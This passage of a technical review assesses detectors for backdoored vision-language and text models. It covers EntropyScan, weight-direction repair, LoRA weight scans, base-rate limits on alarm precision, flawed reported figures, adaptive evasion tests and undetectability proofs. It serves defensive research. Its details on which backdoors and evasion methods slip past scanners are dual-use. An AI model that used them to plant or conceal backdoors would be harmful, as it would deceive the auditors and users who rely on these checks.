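To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly swap captions between a small share of the images in the clean training sets, at the same rates as the attacks but with no trigger or consistent target, and train models on the result. If EntropyScan flagged these models, it would be detecting mismatched image-caption pairs. If it flagged only the backdoored models, the case that backdoors leave a specific trace would be much stronger.

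For now, an alarm from EntropyScan is evidence that a model's training differed from the reference model's in some unusual way. This may be enough reason to reject a download when a safer model is available, but it is weak grounds for accusing a supplier of planting a backdoor.

### Traces in the weights

A defender who has the official release can also compare its weights, W₀, with the suspect model's weights, W, without running the model on any images. The difference, ΔW = W − W₀, contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

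In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by how much each contributes. The contributions were nearly the same size in backdoored and clean models, so a scan of their sizes alone would find nothing unusual.

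The directions themselves differed. Yang and colleagues computed the angles between the top five directions from a backdoored update and the top five from a clean one. The angle is near 0° when both updates contain a direction and near 90° when the clean update lacks it. Across six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, most angles were below 30°, but one was always above 70°, which means its cosine similarity with the closest direction in the clean set was below about 0.34.

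Removing such directions from the weights lowered the attack success rate from at least 82% to 0%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions gave very uneven results, so the effect depends on which directions the defender removes.

A defender normally has no clean version of the suspect's update. Yang and colleagues approximate one by training the official model on 64 clean examples for eight steps, then remove every direction in the suspect's update at an angle above 50°. The whole repair takes less than a minute on one graphics card.

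A detector that used the same rule to flag any model with such a direction would raise false alarms, because the rule also found such directions in all four clean fine-tuned models that the researchers tried. Ordinary training data can evidently also push the weights in directions that 64 examples do not reproduce. The number of directions or the size of the angles might still separate backdoored models from clean ones, but Yang and colleagues do not report these figures for the clean models.

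The method is therefore more useful for repairing a model as a precaution than for testing whether it has a backdoor. The repair raised the performance score for three of the four clean models, but lowered it from 71.0 to 66.9 for LLaVA on visual questions.

*ProjLens* also found that the contributions of the directions looked unremarkable overall, while the backdoor depended on only a few of them. The paper looked for individual neurons in the projector that respond only to the trigger and found none. The distributions of neuron activity with and without the trigger were almost identical. This comparison could miss a handful of neurons among thousands, but the result suggests that a scanner like ABS, which looks for single suspicious neurons, would have difficulty with these projectors.

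### Weight scans of text models

Researchers have gone further with text-only models, for which people share many LoRA updates online. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise each LoRA in 20 numbers, five for each of four kinds of attention matrix. A logistic regression trained on these numbers classified every unseen LoRA correctly in three families of language model.

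*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) scores each LoRA by the standard deviation of its update sizes across 196 weight matrices. All 30 poisoned LoRAs scored higher than all four clean ones, and computing the score took less than a second.

The margin was only about 1%, though. The highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. The four clean LoRAs differed only in their random seeds. A longer training run or a different task could easily change the value by more than 1%, so a defender would need clean LoRAs much like the suspect one before trusting this threshold.

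The results for text models also conflict with those for VLMs about which properties of the weights reveal a backdoor. In the text models, the sizes of the updates separated poisoned from clean LoRAs, while several measures of how concentrated each update was in a few directions did little better than guessing. In Yang and colleagues' connectors, the directions were informative and the sizes were not. Both findings may be right, since the models and the trained components differ, but a weight scan developed for text models may not work on LLaVA.

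### What the auditor still doesn't know

When EntropyScan flags a model, it does not identify the trigger or the target. The auditor therefore cannot show the supplier an image that sets off the backdoor, measure how often the backdoor works, or tell whether it inserts a slogan or disables the safety rules. If the supplier blames unusual training data, the auditor cannot demonstrate a backdoor in response. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner detect fewer kinds of backdoor, but when they succeed, they return text that a person can read or test.

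Without a reconstructed trigger, repair is also more limited, because the repair methods that go with Neural Cleanse, InverTune and CLIP-Inspector all need one. Yang and colleagues' repair needs only the official weights and a few clean examples.

Since EntropyScan is fast, an auditor could use it to choose which models to examine with slower methods. But if it missed a backdoor, such as one in the later layers, the auditor would not examine that model further.

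The embedding shift in *ProjLens* might hint at the target. *ProjLens* treated the shift's main direction as a word embedding and looked up the closest tokens in the language model's vocabulary. For the refusal backdoor, the most frequent results included "I", "m" and "given", which all occur in the planted refusal, where the model says "I'm sorry" and that it cannot follow "the given instruction". The direction was nearly the same for ordinary images, so an auditor could compute it from clean photographs and the official model.

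*ProjLens* does not test this as a way to inspect unknown models, and it shows the decoded words only for the refusal backdoor. A projector trained on harmless questions might produce the most common answers in its training data, such as "yes" and "no", which would tell an auditor little. The auditor would have more reason to investigate if a model sold for captioning produced the beginning of a refusal.

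## How much do the reported detection rates prove?

*Assimilation Matters* reports that AMDET, the scanner for text encoders, has an average recall of 89% and an average precision of 92%. About nine in ten of the encoders it flagged were backdoored, but half of the encoders in the test were backdoored. Backdoors are probably much rarer in a public repository, so most of AMDET's alarms there could be false.

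### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

AMDET's false positive rate can be estimated from its average recall and precision. Suppose a test has 1,000 backdoored and 1,000 clean encoders. With a recall of 88.9%, AMDET flags 889 of the backdoored ones. With a precision of 91.9%, those 889 are 91.9% of all the encoders it flags, so it flags about 967 in total. About 78 of these are clean, which gives a false positive rate of about 7.8%.

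Now suppose an auditor scans 10,000 downloaded encoders, of which 1 in 100 is backdoored:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Clean | 779 | 9,121 | 9,900 |
| Total | 868 | 9,132 | 10,000 |

Only about one in ten flagged encoders is backdoored. A pass is more reliable, because only about 1 in 830 of the encoders that pass is backdoored, compared with 1 in 100 before scanning. This assumes that attackers use backdoors like those in the test.

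Nobody knows what share of published models is backdoored. If it is 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 90 flagged models is actually backdoored. If the auditor scans only models that already look suspicious, and 1 in 5 of those is backdoored, about 3 in 4 flagged models are.

The average also doesn't show that the false positive rate was zero for SigLIP but about 13% for CLIP. If 1 in 100 CLIP encoders were backdoored, only about 1 in 15 flagged encoders would actually have a backdoor.

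Scanning the flagged encoders with a second detector could help. If that detector had the same error rates as AMDET and made its errors independently, 79 backdoored and 61 clean encoders would still be flagged, so more than half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because many clean encoders descend from the same official CLIP, and a natural trigger they inherited could cause false alarms in both detectors.

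If 1 model in 100 is backdoored and a single scan has a recall of 89%, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct.

### What a small test can rule out

Two detectors raised no false alarms in their developers' tests. SEER, which scans CLIP's image encoder, flagged none of 50 clean models, and EntropyScan, which measures attention in generative VLMs, flagged none of 96. But a detector with a substantial false positive rate can still raise no false alarms in a small test.

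If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. For SEER's 50 models, this chance is 5% when p is 5.8%, so the result is hard to reconcile with a higher rate but consistent with any lower one. This upper limit is approximately 3/n.

CLIP-Inspector, which scans CLIP classifiers with learned prompts, was tested on only ten clean models and flagged one of them. The table gives the upper limit on the false-alarm rate for all three detectors, and the share of alarms that would be correct at that limit if 1 model in 100 were backdoored.

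| Detector | False alarms | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Correct alarms at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEER | 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 14% |
| EntropyScan | 0 of 96 | 3.1% | 24% |
| CLIP-Inspector | 1 of 10 | 39% | 2% |

These false positive rates are worst cases, and the true rates may be much lower. But the tests can't show whether a detector's alarms are nearly always right or usually wrong. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.9%, researchers would need to test about 330 clean models without a single false alarm. AMDET's test had 1,800 clean encoders, so its false positive rate of about 8% is better established than EntropyScan's rate of zero.

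The mix of models also affects CLIP-Inspector's reported accuracy. Jindal and colleagues report that it classified 47 of 50 models correctly, or 94%. Since 40 of the 50 were backdoored, a detector that flagged every model would be 80% accurate. CLIP-Inspector found 38 of the 40 backdoored models.

Recall is uncertain for the same reason. EntropyScan's recall of 87.5% on ShadowCast models that misidentify a subject fits 14 detections out of 16. With so few models, the true recall could be anywhere between about 62% and 98%.

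These limits are valid only if the clean models are independent examples of the models an auditor will encounter. But Ge and colleagues matched each clean model to a backdoored one, so where two attacks differed only in how much data they poisoned, the matching clean models probably had nearly the same training. These 96 models would then provide less information than 96 unrelated ones. AMDET's 1,800 clean encoders were all trained on COCO captions, and an encoder fine-tuned on legal documents or product listings might behave differently.

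### Figures that do not agree

AMDET's precision on CLIP is 87% to 88% in the main results but 76% in later experiments with the same default thresholds. The percentages are precise enough to suggest the underlying counts. They fit 275 detections among 300 backdoored encoders and 40 false alarms in the main test with a text target, and 146 detections among 150 backdoored encoders and 47 false alarms in the later experiments. If each test had as many clean encoders as backdoored ones, the false positive rate was 13% in the main test and 31% in the later experiments.

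When the researchers made the curvature condition stricter in the later experiments, recall fell to 90%, close to the main result, but precision rose only to 78%, so a different balance between misses and false alarms doesn't explain the gap. The paper gives two values for the loss weights, so the two sets of experiments may have used different ones. If 1 encoder in 100 were backdoored, a false positive rate of 31% would mean that only about 1 alarm in 33 was correct.

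The F1 scores in the EntropyScan paper have a different problem. The scores for individual attacks are the ordinary average of precision and recall, (P + R) / 2, instead of 2PR / (P + R). This makes little difference when both values are high, but a lot when one is low:

| Detector and ShadowCast task | Precision | Recall | F1 in the paper | Correct F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntropyScan, misidentify a subject | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.933 |
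| Activation clustering, misidentify a subject | 1.000 | 0.094 | 0.547 | 0.172 |
| Activation clustering, describe a subject misleadingly | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0 |

In the last row, activation clustering, the older method, flagged no models, so its precision should be undefined, but it still received a score of 0.500. Correcting the formula lowers activation clustering's average from 0.867 to about 0.76, so EntropyScan's advantage is larger than the paper's F1 scores suggest.

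Ge and colleagues also overstate EntropyScan's average recall on ShadowCast by mistakenly reporting the average of the two F1 scores, 0.9535. The two recall values average about 0.907, so EntropyScan misses about 9% of the ShadowCast models rather than 5%.

The paper also describes how the researchers adapted two more methods, BYE and SRD, for comparison with EntropyScan, but it gives no results for either. The published comparison is therefore only with activation clustering. Both detectors found every VL-Trojan model, and these seem to make up a third of the 96 backdoored models, so much of the test does little to show which detector is better.

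### Attackers who know the detector

The detection rates given so far are for attackers who did not try to evade detection. The AMDET, EntropyScan and CLIP-Inspector papers also report tests against attackers who knew how the detector worked and trained their models to evade it. Zhu and colleagues report no such test for SEER.

Evasion was partly successful against EntropyScan. Ge and colleagues trained ShadowCast models with increasing pressure to avoid detection:

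| Pressure to evade | Attack success rate | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 0.906 |
| Level 1 | 81.4% | 0.874 |
| Level 2 | 78.3% | 0.889 |
| Level 3 | 74.8% | 0.860 |
| Level 4 | 70.3% | 0.813 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that EntropyScan is resilient because stronger evasion made the attack less effective. But at the highest evasion level, the average AUC was 0.813, barely above the detection threshold of 0.8, so some individual models probably fell below it. Recall was probably also lower than the 87.5% in the main test, where the average AUC was 0.852. The weakened attack still worked 70% of the time, which is dangerous. The experiment didn't test stronger evasion. It also covered only ShadowCast, so it's unknown whether jailbreak backdoors, the kind EntropyScan is most useful for detecting, could evade it more easily.

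AMDET's recall was 97.5% without evasion, 96.0% with moderate evasion pressure and 97.1% with the most pressure. The attack still worked, with a success rate of 97.5% or higher, but the attempt to hide it barely reduced detection. This is evidence that one way of evading AMDET is ineffective, but it doesn't show that evasion is difficult in general.

These recall figures are also close to the 97% recall in the later CLIP experiments, where precision was only 76%. The paper doesn't report false alarms for this test, but if the researchers used the same settings, AMDET's robustness came with many false alarms.

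Jindal and colleagues trained ten models to evade CLIP-Inspector, one for each dataset. Evasion weakened the attack, whose average success rate fell from 99.0% to 64.1% on classes used in training and from 96.7% to 48.0% on new classes. They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten models.

The count should apparently be seven under their own rule, which requires a reconstructed trigger to work on at least half of the images. They exclude a human-action classifier because its trigger worked on 31.0% of images, but they seem to count a texture classifier whose trigger worked on 31.5%. The remaining miss was a satellite-photo classifier, whose anomaly score was below the threshold.

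Jindal and colleagues write that any adaptation that makes detection harder would inevitably harm the attack, but testing one method of evasion can't establish this. DECREE's developers also found that evasion weakened the backdoor, yet Liu and Zhang later evaded DECREE while barely weakening the attack.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one much better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The backdoors might still be detectable in principle, but only with an impractical amount of computation.

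They proved two kinds of result, which differ in what the defender has.

If a defender can only send inputs to a classifier and observe its outputs, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that the defender cannot efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions disagree. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe.

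If the defender also has the weights and the training data, the result covers only certain simple learning methods, such as training a classifier on randomly chosen features. The attacker must control the random choices made during training. The proof also relies on stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are.

Model scanners such as EntropyScan and AMDET use the weights, so the more limited result is the relevant one. It doesn't cover LLaVA or CLIP, which are much more complex than the models in the proof. Unlike the backdoors in the proof, the attacks in the detection tests fine-tune a public model on poisoned data or with a special loss, and nothing guarantees that this leaves no trace.

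If its assumptions hold, the theorem means that no efficient scanner can detect every possible backdoor in every kind of model. This is consistent with the detection rates that researchers have measured for known attacks. To guarantee that an efficient scanner detects every backdoor in VLMs, researchers would need a proof based on some special property of VLMs, and no such proof appears to exist. The theorem doesn't settle whether a defender can remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

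### Which models and triggers the tests cover

The published results cover a small part of the possible combinations of model and trigger:

| Detector | Models tested | Attacks or triggers tested |
|---|---|---|
| SEER | CLIP with five different image encoders | Patches, Blended, BadEncoder |
| AMDET | Text encoders of CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP | Fixed texts of 1 to 15 tokens |
| CLIP-Inspector | One size of CLIP, mostly with learned prompts | Faint noise, Blended, a few altered pixels, warping |
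| EntropyScan | LLaVA-1.5 and Otter-3B | ShadowCast, ImgTrojan, VL-Trojan |

Only the last row contains generative VLMs. Both models are from 2023, and the largest version has 13 billion parameters. EntropyScan's tests also use only one model family for each attack, so the perfect score for VL-Trojan on Otter could mean that the attack is easy to detect, that backdoors in Otter are easy to detect, or both. Ge and colleagues themselves suggest that VL-Trojan is easier to detect.

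Results from one model family may not hold for another. Prodhan and colleagues planted the same type of backdoor in three generative VLMs, using a trigger that changes frequency components across the whole image. They tested Beatrix, which examines individual inputs instead of scanning the model. Its AUC was 0.990 for BLIP-2, 0.810 for InstructBLIP and 0.578 for LLaVA. A model scanner's accuracy could vary as much between models, but nobody appears to have tested one on this attack.

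Triggers based on meaning are another gap. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that activates when the question doesn't match the image, for example when the question describes an object as red but it is white in the picture. The average attack success rate across four VLMs was over 98%. Trigger inversion has no fixed pattern or phrase to reconstruct, since "red" is harmless in a question about a red bus. EntropyScan doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger, so it might detect such a model, but this is untested. The only defences Zhong and colleagues tried were changing the system prompt and fine-tuning the model further, and neither worked.

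Some attacks use a different trigger for every input, and AMDET's assumption of one fixed trigger excludes them. CLIP-Inspector came closest to testing such attacks with WaNet, and flagged nine of the ten models. WaNet changes different pixels in each image but applies the same warp every time, so this result may not extend to attacks that compute a new trigger for each image.

### Public collections and independent tests

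Independent researchers could check these results most easily with a shared collection of clean and backdoored models. Ge and colleagues write that they had to train their own because no public collection existed for scanning generative VLMs. The closest collection is TrojVQA, but its models choose from a fixed list of answers. The US research agency IARPA released many test models through its TrojAI programme, including image classifiers and language models, but apparently no generative VLMs.

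*BackdoorVLM* may partly fill this gap. It promises to release its backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But the benchmark is designed to compare attacks, and its clean models are the original releases, without the fine-tuning that the backdoored models received.

That difference would make a test of model scanners far too easy. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA's captioning score (CIDEr) from 106 to about 126, and Qwen's from 38 to about 137, whichever attack the researchers used. A scanner could separate the two groups by caption style without detecting any backdoors. A fair test would also need clean models fine-tuned on the same roughly 20,000 ordinary examples.

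There also appear to be no independent replications of EntropyScan's results, and its developers had not yet released their code when they published the paper. AMDET is not an independent check on EntropyScan's approach, because all four AMDET developers also worked on EntropyScan.

Detectors have often done worse when other researchers retested them, as BAIT did in Microsoft's tests and DECREE did on CLIP models with concepts as triggers. New tests often use harder attacks or different models, so a lower result does not mean the original was wrong. But an auditor will also face attacks and models that the detector's developers did not choose.

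The same attack can give different results in different laboratories. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, ShadowCast succeeded 73% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 0.86% of the data poisoned, and 81% of the time with 1.42% poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM*, it never succeeded on the same model with about 1% poisoned. The two groups used different training data and may have counted successes differently. A detection rate for "ShadowCast on LLaVA" therefore applies only to the version tested, and another group's version may leave a stronger trace, a weaker one or none.
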